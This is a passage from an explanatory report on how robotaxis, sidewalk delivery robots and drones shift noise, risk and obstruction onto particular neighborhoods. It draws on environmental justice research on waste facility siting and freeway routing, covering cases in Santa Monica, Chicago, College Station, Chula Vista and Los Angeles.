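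If a robotaxi pass carried 18 percent of the risk of a human-driven one, A's threshold would fall to 144, still above 120. A could break even through its own residents' rides only if that figure were 15 percent or less.

B has more than twice as many robotaxis on its streets as A, so a map of robotaxi traffic alone would make B look like the burdened district. A map of rides alone would make A look underserved but not burdened. The four-fifths reduction applies only to injuries, so someone trying to sleep in A still hears all 800 passes, as well as the depot.

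Some changes could help one district without hurting the other. Opening the depot's gate onto a main road instead of a residential street could remove most of the 800 passes from A's side streets, perhaps without reducing rides in B.

### What navigation apps did to side streets

Cities have already dealt with navigation apps that send cars down side streets. These apps estimate how long each stretch of road will take, largely from the movement of phones along it, and suggest the fastest route. When a highway backs up, a residential street may save a driver two minutes, and the app sends thousands of drivers the same way. The calculation includes drivers' time but not residents' quiet or safety.

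Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge to Manhattan, tried to stop this. In January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to non-residents during the morning and evening rush. Residents displayed yellow tags in their cars, and other drivers risked a $200 fine. A woman from a nearby town sued, and in August 2018 a state judge struck down the ordinances because the borough had not got approval from the state transportation department.

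The judge ruled on who had the authority to close the streets and did not decide whether Leonia was carrying an unfair share of the region's traffic. Both sides of that question had a reasonable case. Leonia's residents had not chosen to live on a bridge approach. But they also drove through other towns, and closing their streets could push the same cars into the next borough, whose residents had no vote on the closure.

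Cities could find it easier to keep robotaxis off a street than drivers who use navigation apps. A robotaxi company can take a street off the map for its whole fleet at once, whereas a town that wants app traffic off a street has to persuade several app companies, and drivers can still ignore the app. A 2024 California act already lets emergency officials send a robotaxi company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area, according to the California State Assembly. The power is for emergencies, so a city can't use it against everyday cut-through traffic.

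Outside emergencies, a city can mostly only ask a robotaxi company to change its routes. Santa Monica asked Waymo to take wider routes around the depot, but Waymo found them too burdensome. Longer routes take more of the company's time and battery charge, and the people who benefit pay it nothing.

It is also unclear which streets a city should ask robotaxis to use. Sending them along main roads would spare quiet blocks, but many people live in apartments there and already put up with more noise and exhaust. Spreading them over many side streets would put a smaller burden on each household but take them past far more homes.

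### Did the freeway order move cars onto local streets?

California's order of November 11, 2026 is a chance to see a fleet's routes change overnight. The day after the Route 101 incident, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, Potter reported. The Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed restrictions after Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), but it concluded that the restrictions had not solved the problem.

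Until April 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. New rules let it restrict a fleet by area, hours, number of cars or type of road, according to the California State Assembly paper. It could therefore take Waymo off freeways and leave the rest of the service running.

The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the department has set no end date. Aguilar Prieto lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 30, Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) still described freeway rides as paused in every market. Rides on surface streets continue.

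A rider who wants to cross Los Angeles can now take a slower Waymo on local streets, use another kind of transport or stay home. Each rider who still takes a Waymo moves a robotaxi trip from the freeway to local streets. Some trips have almost certainly moved this way, but there are no published data on how many. Waymo's report for October to December is due on February 1, 2027, under the CPUC schedule.

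An earlier pause in freeway rides gives a hint. Waymo stopped them in May 2026 and resumed them at some point after filing a recall report in June, so it offered them in April but for little or none of June. Between those two months, Waymo's trips in California fell 5 percent, from about 47,200 a day to 45,000, according to monthly figures on Platform Aeronaut. Miles with a passenger fell 6 percent, from about 186,000 a day to 175,000.

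So most of the service continued without freeways. If freeways accounted for more than about 6 percent of passenger miles in April, local streets carried more passenger miles in June than in April. A freeway share that high seems likely because the service had promoted freeway rides, but the public totals don't list freeway miles separately. The comparison is also rough, because demand changes with the season and some values are missing from the filings.

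The February report will have the same weakness. If a ten-mile freeway trip becomes a ten-mile trip past houses and schools, the statewide mileage stays the same. The change would be visible only if the state published miles by type of road or cities counted the cars themselves.

The ban may still be justified. Earlier fixes had not removed a specific danger to road crews working behind cones, and the extra cars on local streets are, by Waymo's figures, much safer than human-driven ones. But some traffic has moved from the freeway to those streets, and no one can currently tell the people there how much.

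## Sidewalk robots and drones: Chicago, College Station and Chula Vista

California issues robotaxi permits, so a state agency could take Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. Other authorities control the spaces that sidewalk robots and drones use. Chicago runs its own permit program for delivery robots, and its aldermen, who each represent one ward on the city council, have influenced where the robots go. In College Station, Texas, the federal government decided how many delivery drones Amazon could fly over the city. In Chula Vista, California, the police department flies the drones.

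### Chicago's sidewalk trial

Chicago's council approved a trial of food delivery robots in 2022. The small two-year pilot would test them among pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks (City of Chicago, 2022). Gia Biagi, the transportation commissioner at the time, wanted to know whether the robots could safely replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Almost any new object on a busy sidewalk inconveniences someone, so the pilot's findings depend a lot on how the city measures inconvenience.

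Coco Robotics put its first robots in two Chicago wards in late 2024. Its rival Serve launched 50 more in September 2025, in 14 neighborhoods (Serve Robotics, 2025). They ranged from Lincoln Park, one of the city's wealthiest areas, to West Garfield Park, one of its poorest. Together the companies had about 100 robots by May 2026, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (GRASP Lab, 2026), a news article that a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania republished.

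A robot collects an order from a restaurant and rolls to the customer at no more than 5 mph. A person watches each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and remote staff step in when necessary. CBS News found that the permit terms require both companies to report injuries. Two city departments review the companies' monthly reports.

McDevitt reported that an ordinance proposed in May 2025 would renew the permit and let the robots carry other companies' advertising. Advertising could give an operator a reason to keep robots on crowded sidewalks even when they have nothing to deliver.

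The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it. That will be almost five years after the council voted for the two-year trial, but the first robots did not arrive until more than two years after the vote.

### Complaints, injuries and broken glass

Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, found the robots amusing until his family had to step out of one's way. He started a petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, that asks the city to pause the pilot until it releases its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing that also covers lost jobs, and sets clear rules. By December 8, 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) reported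 about 3,700 signatures in March.

By contrast, Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Both counts could be accurate. Most people who visit a petition's website already have a complaint, and someone who had to step into the gutter can file a report there. A company counts only the events it notices and considers safety incidents.

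Neither count shows what share of pedestrians a robot delayed or blocked, which the city would need to know to answer Biagi's question. In December 2025 the city added a category for robots to 311, its service for non-emergency complaints. Residents now have an official place to report problems, but the data will still include only the problems they choose to report.

At least one person needed medical care. A 33-year-old man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but the company later processed a claim for him.

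In March 2026, robots shattered two bus shelters within three days. A Serve robot drove into the first after three of its sensors failed at once, according to the company. Two days later, a remote operator steered a Coco robot through the second, in dull light that made the glass hard for its sensors to detect. Relying on human supervision therefore carries its own risk, since the operator helped cause the Coco crash.

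The crashes hurt nobody, and the city held the companies responsible for the repairs. Serve slowed its robots near shelters, while Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what the city needed to improve. That is a fair description of a trial, but the people waiting for buses had not agreed to participate.

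On August 31, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station for the day. The company apologized and blamed a deployment error that rerouted several robots at once (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

The companies' main defense is that robots replace cars. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ Chicago that without a robot the same burrito would arrive in "a car or a truck or something else". A robot that replaces a car trip probably reduces traffic and the risk of a serious crash. The gain is smaller if it replaces a courier on a bicycle or a customer who would have walked. Even when the city benefits overall, the robot moves some inconvenience from the road to the sidewalk, where pedestrians bear it.

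### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

A stopped robot that most people can step around may block a wheelchair user. On a five-foot-wide sidewalk, a two-foot-wide robot leaves three feet, the minimum clear width in federal accessibility standards, but only if it stops at the very edge. Someone who needs a ramp to get back onto the sidewalk can't go around the robot by stepping off the curb.

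Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, had this problem in 2019. She was crossing a street when a robot from Starship, another delivery company, stopped on the curb ramp she needed to leave the road, leaving her stuck in front of traffic.

Blind pedestrians may not know what has stopped in front of them or which way it will move next, and a robot doesn't necessarily respond as a person would. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, described stopping on a sidewalk with her guide dog, Mylo, to see whether an approaching robot would go around them. The robot stopped about a foot from Mylo's nose and stayed there.

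In both cases the robot stopped when unsure, which engineers usually regard as safe. Stopping prevents a collision, so the event may never appear in a company's safety report, even though it leaves the person in front of the robot in danger or unable to pass. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, noted only a few incidents in Canadian cities where small numbers of robots run, but warned that wider use could cause more problems for pedestrians and wheelchair users. A city that counts only injuries could miss many of these problems.

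Average delay also understates this harm. If a robot delays a hundred pedestrians by one second each and traps one wheelchair user in the road, the average is tiny. Some disabled people benefit from food delivery, but human couriers already provide it, so a delivery robot helps them less than a robotaxi helps a blind rider whom drivers keep refusing. A city could reduce the harm by banning robots from waiting on or near curb ramps and checking their location records for violations.

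### One ward refuses and another invites

Several Chicago aldermen asked residents what they thought of the robots. Bennett Lawson sent a survey to the 44th Ward in November 2025, and Angela Clay asked for residents' views in the 46th the next month. The clearest result came from the 1st Ward, where Coco and Serve wanted to expand across the whole ward early in 2026. In a survey by the ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, 83.7 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan.

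La Spata refused the expansion and told residents so in a February newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*. Wilkins, in *You've Been Served*, called the decision an effective ban on expansion. People who dislike robots were probably more likely to answer, so actual opposition may be lower than 83.7 percent. But supporters could answer too, and a majority that large gave La Spata good reason to refuse.

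The refusal worked as a veto, though that power appears to rest on custom. Chicago's council and city departments have traditionally deferred to aldermen on matters inside their wards. If the departments stopped deferring, La Spata might have only one of the council's 50 votes.

On the South Side, Alderman Will Hall invited Serve into the 6th Ward. In Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*, Hall argued that new technology had too often skipped the South Side or arrived there late, and said the ward would take the robots "on our terms". Nearly 100 people met the robots at a company event on June 2, and Serve bought gift cards and free meals from local restaurants. That spending helped the local area, but a free lunch with the company is weaker evidence of what residents want than a survey, even a self-selected one.

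Serve kept expanding in Chicago despite the petition and La Spata's refusal. By early December 2026, it had added Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, an area with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

Letting wards decide is attractive because one neighborhood may want the service while another does not. It could also push robots toward wards with less organized residents, though two wards are too few to show such a pattern, and Hall sees the service as something the South Side had lacked. A ward's decision also does little for disabled residents if the majority wants robots, because few of their neighbors share the risk of being trapped at a curb.

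Wards can have this influence only because Illinois law allows it. A 2023 bill would have authorized delivery robots on any sidewalk in the state at up to 10 mph (Illinois General Assembly, 2023), twice the speed that Chicago's operators now use. Virginia passed the first state law on sidewalk robots in 2017. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows much larger robots, which can weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 mph on a sidewalk. A robot of that size could do far more harm than the ones that broke Chicago's bus shelters.

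Pedestrians in Chicago may have stronger rights over images of their faces than over the sidewalk. In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy*. Illinois generally requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Ordinary video does not necessarily count as such a scan, so the cases may depend on what the robots' software does with the video.

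### Amazon's drones in College Station

Amazon began delivering by drone in College Station, Texas, in December 2022. The drones took off near houses, and neighbors complained about the noise. One told CNBC in 2024 that the drones sounded like a giant hive of bees.

That year Amazon asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to raise its daily limit from 200 flights to 469. It also wanted to fly from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and to expand its delivery area from about 44 square miles to 174. It planned to use the MK30, a newer drone it described as quieter. Mayor John Nichols wrote to the FAA in July 2024 about residents' noise concerns.

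The larger area would have spread the deliveries over more neighborhoods, but every flight would still have started and ended at the same site. With 469 flights over 15 hours, one drone would take off and another would land about every two minutes. People near the launch site would hear much more noise than a customer who received one parcel, much as the Broadway neighbors in Santa Monica bear the noise of a citywide robotaxi service.

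The FAA had to study the environmental effects before it could approve the change. It measures aircraft noise as a day-night average, which spreads the sound energy over 24 hours and adds 10 decibels to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The agency normally treats an increase of at least 1.5 decibels as significant if it brings the average at a home to 65 or more.

A drone service can make a lot of flights without reaching that threshold. If *N* identical daytime flights each expose a house to a sound energy of *L* decibels, measured as if it all arrived in one second, the average is:

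average = *L* + 10 log₁₀(*N*) − 49.4

The last number averages the energy over the 86,400 seconds in a day. If *L* is 75, then 200 flights a day give an average of 48.6 decibels and 469 give 52.3. More than doubling the flights adds only 3.7 decibels. Reaching an average of 65 decibels would take about 8,600 flights a day, or one every six seconds from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m.

The average is useful for comparing airports, but residents hear individual takeoffs. The 65-decibel threshold may be too high even for ordinary aircraft. The FAA's Neighborhood Environmental Survey, published in 2021, estimated that around two-thirds of people living with that average noise level were highly annoyed by aircraft noise, compared with about one in eight in older research.

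The FAA found no significant environmental impact and cleared the expansion. Amazon had already told residents it would look for another site, and the noise stopped when it ended its College Station service in 2025. No regulator had ruled that the drones were too loud.

### Why cities control the launch site but not the flight

College Station could write to the FAA, but it could not limit flights. Federal law gives the national government control of U.S. airspace, and courts have rejected local attempts to share that control. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a curfew in Burbank, California, that stopped jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The court reasoned that if many cities set their own curfews, the FAA could not manage air traffic and noise as one system.

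The same problem arises with drones. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned drones below 400 feet over private property unless the owner agreed. This was a local consent rule in the strict sense, because each landowner had a veto. The judge found that it conflicted with federal rules, which generally require drones to fly below 400 feet, so the ordinance could have kept them out of most of the city. Texas also bars its cities from making most drone rules.

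Cities do control land, so they can use zoning to keep the sites where companies launch, charge and load delivery drones away from homes. College Station's council had this power in 2022, when it approved the zoning change that Amazon needed. It could have insisted on a more distant site, but a condition that limited the number or hours of flights might have conflicted with federal law. A city would also find it much harder to defend a nighttime ban on drones like the one Santa Monica won against Waymo before the appeal court paused it.

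The FAA consulted residents during the federal review, but it could still approve every flight Amazon had requested despite their comments about the noise.

### Police drones over Chula Vista

Chula Vista, a city between San Diego and the Mexican border, started sending police drones to emergency calls in 2018. Pilots fly them from police headquarters. A drone can arrive before a patrol car and show officers whether, for example, a man reported to have a gun is holding one. That can help the caller and may keep officers from using force.

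Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx examined nearly 10,000 of these flights for WIRED in *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (2024). The records, from July 2021 to September 2023, came from the department's public website. The reporters mapped more than 22 million points along the flight paths and compared them with census data on the neighborhoods below. They found that residents of poorer areas, mostly on the city's west side, were exposed to the drones far more than wealthier residents. They could find no relevant emergency call or stated purpose for about one flight in ten.

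The department replied that its drones go where people call for help, which could explain much of the gap. Suppose residents of a western district make 1,000 emergency calls, residents of an eastern district of the same size make 200, and the police send a drone to 30 percent of the calls in each. The police would be treating calls from both districts alike, but western residents would live with 300 flights and eastern residents with 60.

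Flight paths alone cannot show whether an area gets more drone flights because it has more calls or because police send drones to more of those calls. Matching flights to calls would help show whether similar calls get a drone more often in one district than another. But the records would not show whether a caller was a resident asking for help or someone from elsewhere reporting a resident. They also cannot measure how much crime there is, since people in some neighborhoods may be more willing to call the police than people in others.

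A drone flies over homes between its launch site and the location of a call, so people who never call the police can still live under a busy route. The department says its pilots point the camera toward the horizon on the way to a scene, which should reduce how much of the yards below it records. The path data don't show where the camera was pointing, so they can't be used to check this, and people on the ground still hear the drone.

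The reply about emergency calls is therefore a better answer to a charge of bias than to a complaint about burden. Even if every flight had a good reason, residents of the west side would still have more drones overhead. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how much the flights help them, which neither flight paths nor call records measure.

Chula Vista's residents have more power over police drones than College Station's had over Amazon's. The FAA still controls the airspace, but the city owns the program, so the council could limit which calls get a drone or end the flights. The west side would need support from council members from the rest of the city to do either.

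### Who gave permission for New York's trash robots

Researchers from Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York, put two wheeled trash barrels in public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. The barrels rolled up to people, who could throw their trash in. The barrels appeared to drive themselves, but two researchers sat nearby and steered them with hidden game controllers. Another researcher interviewed people afterward.

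Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) report in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* that they got insurance against damage and written permission from the business improvement district that managed each site. A business improvement district is an organization that looks after a commercial area and is funded by a charge on local property owners. The team found these districts the most approachable of the bodies that manage the city's public space. Parks had a longer approval process and could restrict how long a study ran.

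*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes how a plaza's owner helped choose the robot that would be used there. The team first proposed robotic chairs for Astor Place in Manhattan but worried that moving chairs could injure someone. The owner suggested robotic trash barrels instead, because visitors left litter on the tables and the barrels could help the janitors without replacing them. This discussion took place before any robot arrived and led to a safer and more useful machine. An early hearing on the Santa Monica depot might have improved that project in the same way.

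The people using the plaza had no part in that discussion. The researchers put up no signs because they wanted natural reactions. They asked people for consent after an interaction with a robot and did not ask those who only passed by. Research rules permit this when the risk is minimal. The barrels carried visible cameras, but most visitors did not notice two more on a coffee shop wall.

The Astor Place study covered 274 interactions and 65 interviews with individuals or groups. Many people liked the robots, but they also wanted to know who had put them there and why, and some considered how the robots would affect vulnerable people. Interviews can easily miss the strongest objections. Bu and Bremers's team warned that people who dislike a robot may quietly avoid it, so a researcher who speaks only to those who approach it will hear too much praise. The same bias could affect the feedback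 a company gets at a lunch for people who come to meet its robots.

The team did get complaints when it temporarily moved the robots to a triangular plaza on a traffic island. The plaza had a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby, so many people were walking through on errands, and some said the robots put people at risk. The researchers had permission from the plaza's manager, but they had not learned from it how commuters and pharmacy customers used the space, and nobody had asked those people before the robots arrived.

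## Waste sites and highways: how unequal burdens arise

A map of Chula Vista's police drone flights shows that poorer residents live under more of them, but not how that came about. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied the same question for hazardous waste sites, and later for traffic. Their field, environmental justice, shares its name with the movement against racial and income disparities in exposure to environmental harm.

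The right fix for an unequal pattern depends on its cause. If companies pick poor neighborhoods for their facilities, fairer siting rules could help. If poor people move in afterward because rents have fallen, the burden will soon become unequal even if the sites were chosen fairly.

### Warren County and the first counts

In 1978, illegal dumpers left PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads. The state needed a landfill for the contaminated soil and considered more than 90 locations. It narrowed them to two, in Chatham and Warren counties, which it judged about equally suitable. The Chatham site was public land that the county refused to sell and the state had no power to take, so the state put the landfill in Warren County.

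The state held a public hearing in Warren County in January 1979, after it had chosen the site. Two-thirds of the people in the surrounding township were Black, and about a third were poor. Opponents lost two lawsuits. In 1982 a federal court rejected a claim of racial discrimination, finding that the state had picked the site mainly because it was available. The protests that followed led to more than 500 arrests. The landfill went to Warren County partly because Chatham County was able to refuse it, though the court may well have been right about the state's motives.

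After the protests, two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, who lived near such landfills. GAO's 1983 report, *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, covered eight southeastern states and identified four landfills that were not attached to a factory. Black residents made up 90, 66, 52 and 38 percent of the population in the census areas containing these landfills, and at least 26 percent of the people in each area were poor. The auditors did not determine who lived in each area when its landfill opened, and four sites are too few to establish a national pattern.

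*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), by the United Church of Christ's racial justice commission, extended the question to the whole country. It compared zip code areas with and without a commercial hazardous waste facility. People of color averaged 12 percent of the population in areas with no facility and 24 percent in areas with one. In areas with two or more, or with one of the country's five largest landfills, they averaged 38 percent. Race predicted the facilities' locations better than income or home values did, even after the commission controlled for region and urbanization.

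The commission also found that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with a closed or abandoned toxic waste site. This is much weaker evidence of inequality, because more than half of all Americans lived in such communities. The law professor Vicki Been pointed out in *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994) that the commission's figures were about 56 percent for people of color and 54 percent for white people.

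### Why the unit of counting changed the answer

In 1994, Douglas Anderton's team at the University of Massachusetts made a similar comparison using census tracts, which are usually smaller than zip code areas, and found no racial disparity. Other national studies that used tracts also found little or no disparity.

These studies compared each facility's own tract with tracts that had no facility. This method can give badly wrong results when a facility is near the edge of its tract. In an invented city, for example, a waste facility lies just inside tract A, a large tract where most people live miles from the facility. A small, crowded tract, B, begins across the road. The method counts tract B as having no facility, even though its residents generally live closer to the facility than those of tract A.

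| | Residents | People of color | Share of area within a mile of the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract A (contains the facility) | 4,000 | 1,000 (25%) | 10% |
| Tract B (across the road) | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 75% |
| Rest of the city | 92,000 | 23,000 (25%) | 0% |

A comparison by tract shows no sign of inequality. People of color make up 25 percent of the population in tract A and 27 percent everywhere else, including tract B.

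A second method, applied to the same residents and facility, draws a one-mile circle around the facility and counts each tract's residents in proportion to the share of the tract's area inside the circle. The circle takes in 400 people from A, of whom 100 are people of color, and 3,000 from B, of whom 2,100 are. People of color are therefore 65 percent of those within a mile and 25 percent of those farther away.

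*Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* (Mohai and Saha, 2007) compared the two methods on 608 real facilities. People of color were 25.4 percent of the population in tracts with a facility and 24.2 percent in other tracts. Combining all the tracts that lay mostly within a mile of a facility instead gave 46.2 percent nearby and 24 percent elsewhere. The proportional method in the example gave similar results. Almost half of the facilities were within a quarter mile of a tract boundary, so the problem in the invented city is common. Tract size also matters, since one tract with a facility covered more than 7,500 square miles and many of its residents may have lived far from the waste.

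Circles also have weaknesses. The proportional method assumes that people are spread evenly across each tract, and distance is only a rough guide to exposure because wind and groundwater carry pollution unevenly. Percentages can also hide the number of people affected. In Been's example, a site could go in a community of 5,000 people, 12 percent of them people of color, or one of 1,000, 20 percent of them people of color. Choosing the smaller community looks less fair by percentage, but it exposes 200 people of color instead of 600.

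The results also depend on the comparison group. Hazardous waste facilities tend to be in cities, where more people of color live, which could explain part of the national gap. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) reduced that problem by comparing people within a mile of ordinary municipal landfills with the rest of the same county. Fewer than half of the landfills had a higher share of minority or low-income residents nearby. So measuring by distance does not always find inequality, and a pattern found around hazardous waste facilities may not hold for other unwanted facilities.

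### Siting, moving and resistance

An unequal pattern can begin with the choice of site. In the early and middle 1900s, American officials deliberately used zoning to put industry in or beside minority neighborhoods, while lenders and racial covenants kept minority families from buying homes elsewhere. A company that buys an industrial lot today may not consider race at all and still end up beside the families those practices confined there. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, a review of earlier research, call this "side-effect" discrimination. A search for cheap land can have the same result, because land is often cheap where poor people live.

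People moving house can produce the same pattern even if the original siting was fair. A noisy or smelly facility makes nearby homes cheaper, so people who can afford to leave do so and people with less money move in. Housing discrimination adds to this by limiting where even well-off Black families can live. The review describes a study by Pais and colleagues (2014) that followed individual households from 1991 to 2007. Among households that moved often, White households tended to move to less and less polluted tracts and Black households to more and more polluted ones. Differences in income and education did not fully explain the gap.

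The third explanation is political. Companies know that opposition can delay a project, so they look for communities with little money, few organizations and little influence over officials. Some poor communities also welcome a facility for the jobs, and accepting one can make the next harder to refuse.

If this explanation is right, siting should become more unequal when the public grows more worried about waste, because wealthy neighborhoods will fight harder and push facilities elsewhere. Saha and Mohai tested this in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* (2005), using facilities that opened in Michigan from 1950 to 1990. They found little disparity before 1970, but it emerged in the 1970s and grew in the 1980s, as disasters such as Love Canal, a New York neighborhood built around a chemical dump, made national news. Cheap land alone can't easily explain that timing,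 since poor areas had cheap land before 1970 too. But federal waste law also changed in those decades, and data from one state aren't enough to separate its effect from that of public concern.

### Who was there first

Data on who lives near a facility today can't show whether the residents or the facility came first. Vicki Been raised this objection in 1994 and then looked up who had lived near two sets of waste sites when officials chose them. Around the four landfills in the 1983 audit, she found unequal siting but no evidence that poor or minority residents moved toward the landfills later. In a somewhat larger set of sites in Houston, she found that officials had disproportionately chosen poor and Black neighborhoods, which then became poorer and more heavily Black as property values fell. Both samples were too small to settle the question.

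Two national studies followed, by Oakes and colleagues in 1996 and by Been and Francis Gupta in 1997. Neither found much evidence that facilities were sited unequally or that minority residents moved in later, but both counted by census tract rather than by distance from a facility. In 2001, Pastor and colleagues used distance in a study of the Los Angeles area. They found that new facilities tended to go where the minority share was already rising or where one minority group was replacing another. They did not find that minority residents moved toward the facilities afterward.

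Mohai and Saha (2015) then ran the first national test of this kind to use distance, in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, a paper that shares its main title with their review. They drew a circle with a radius of 3 kilometers (just under two miles) around each of 319 commercial hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. Using the census nearest each opening date, they compared the people inside the circles with everyone else, and then tracked the population inside the circles through the censuses from 1970 to 2000.

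In every five-year group, people of color made up a larger share of the population near the facilities around the time they opened. The gap then widened, but where earlier census data existed, white residents had already been leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents arriving, in some cases for a decade or two. The widening therefore doesn't by itself show that the facilities drove white residents away. If a neighborhood's white share falls from 80 to 70 percent in the decade before a facility opens and from 70 to 60 percent in the decade after, the facility has had no visible effect on the trend. Counting by tract instead made both the original gap and the later change almost vanish, which probably explains why the earlier national studies found so little.

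The authors also tested whether race still predicted a new facility after accounting for home values, education and occupation. They conclude that it did in nearly every period, but the detailed results are less consistent. With these controls, a larger Black share of the population predicted a facility only from 1976 to 1985. In most other periods, the Hispanic share, the Asian share or both predicted one, but from 1971 to 1975 neither the Black nor the Hispanic share did. Low home values predicted a facility only from 1981 onward, so cheap land may explain some of the later siting.

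The study also covers only facilities still operating in 1999. If better-off neighborhoods had forced some to close by then, the remaining ones would make the original siting look more unequal than it was.

The evidence that hazardous waste facilities were sited unequally is considerably stronger than the evidence for groups moving near them later. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, which traced seven federal cleanup sites from 1970 to 2000, also found little sign of groups moving toward them. It is harder to tell why companies chose the places they did. A neighborhood that is losing long-standing residents may also be losing the people who run its associations, so racial targeting and a search for weak opposition could lead a company to the same neighborhood.

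### Who drives and who breathes the exhaust in Los Angeles

A landfill stays in one place, but cars spread pollution along whatever roads their drivers take. Boeing, Lu and Pilgram (2023), in *Local Inequities in the Relative Production of and Exposure to Vehicular Air Pollution*, asked whether people in Los Angeles County are exposed to traffic pollution in proportion to how much they drive. For 2,238 census tracts, they compared the estimated concentration of fine particles from road traffic with the estimated distance a typical household drives each day. These particles, known as PM2.5, can damage the lungs. The basic model was:

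log(PM2.5) = β₀ + β₁ log(driving) + controls + error

Because pollution and driving are both in logarithms, β₁ is roughly the percentage change in pollution that goes with 1 percent more driving. It was −1.24 with controls for race, income, truck traffic and distance to the nearest highway, and −0.62 after adding population density, housing, street layout and street steepness. The second figure means that a tract whose residents drive 10 percent more than those of an otherwise similar tract has about 6 percent less traffic pollution. Whiter tracts also had less pollution than otherwise similar tracts.

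The relationship between driving and pollution varied across the county. In separate models fitted around each tract, more driving was associated with significantly less pollution in 34 percent of tracts and significantly more in 7 percent. The rest showed no clear relationship.

To find out why, the researchers simulated commutes by the fastest route from home to work. For each tract, they calculated the share of commuting distance through it that white commuters drove, then subtracted the white share of commuters who lived there. The difference was about 13 percentage points beside Interstates 110 and 105, which run through mostly Black and Latino South Los Angeles. It was about minus 10 points beside U.S. Route 101, which crosses affluent and mostly white hills, so the commuters passing through were less white than the commuters who lived there.

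This is good evidence that many white commuters drive through neighborhoods less white than their own, but it does not prove that they cause the whole pollution gap. The simulation ignores traffic jams and estimates commuters' race from the racial makeup of their home census tract. Wind or cleaner cars could also explain part of the gap. Some people may have chosen a central home with more traffic to be close to work, but others had few alternatives.

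### Which neighborhoods stopped the freeways

Decisions about where to build freeways still affect who breathes the exhaust. From the 1950s to the 1970s, planners routed many freeways through city neighborhoods, sometimes in the name of slum clearance. Residents organized against the freeways in what became known as the highway revolts.

Boeing and colleagues recount how protests in Los Angeles stopped an extension of State Route 2 through Beverly Hills and the affluent Westside. People on the Eastside protested too, but the state built several freeways through their poorer and less white neighborhoods. Without the Beverly Hills freeway, many commuters take Interstate 10 through mostly nonwhite areas.

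New Orleans had a similar split. The federal government canceled a riverfront expressway beside the French Quarter in 1969 after a long campaign by preservationists, but Interstate 10 was built over Claiborne Avenue, the main street of the Black neighborhood of Tremé.

Poorer and Black neighborhoods did not always lose. In Washington, D.C., Black residents of Brookland joined white residents of nearby Takoma Park, Maryland, in opposing the North Central Freeway, and the government never built it. An alliance could apparently make up for part of one neighborhood's lack of influence.

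These fights are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of neighborhood won. A fair test would cover every route on the planners' maps and compare the ones they built with the ones they dropped.

### What to expect of depots and fleet routes

The waste and freeway studies did not test robotaxi depots or fleet routes, but their explanations lead to different predictions.

If zoning and cheap land decide where depots go, they will cluster in industrial districts. Cities may encourage this through zoning, as San Francisco's planners proposed in 2022. That would keep depots away from most homes, but the people living closest to industrial land may already have more than their share of traffic. *Visualizing Environmental Justice Issues in Urban Areas with a Community-based Approach* (Flax-Hatch, Srabanti and colleagues, 2021) measured the length of heavy-traffic roads in Chicago's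 industrial corridors within a mile of public schools. The areas with the highest burden had mostly Latino students, whether the analysis used large community areas or smaller census tracts.

If companies look for weak opposition, they will drop plans where neighbors organize and go ahead where they don't. A study of only the depots that opened would miss the abandoned plans, so researchers would also need records of failed proposals. Santa Monica's lawsuit gives operators a reason to prefer cities without depot rules, but those cities are not necessarily poor.

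If burdens become unequal mainly because people move after a site opens, a neighborhood will look ordinary when its depot opens and become poorer over the following years. The Broadway lots are far too new to show such a change, and Santa Monica's rent control would slow it.

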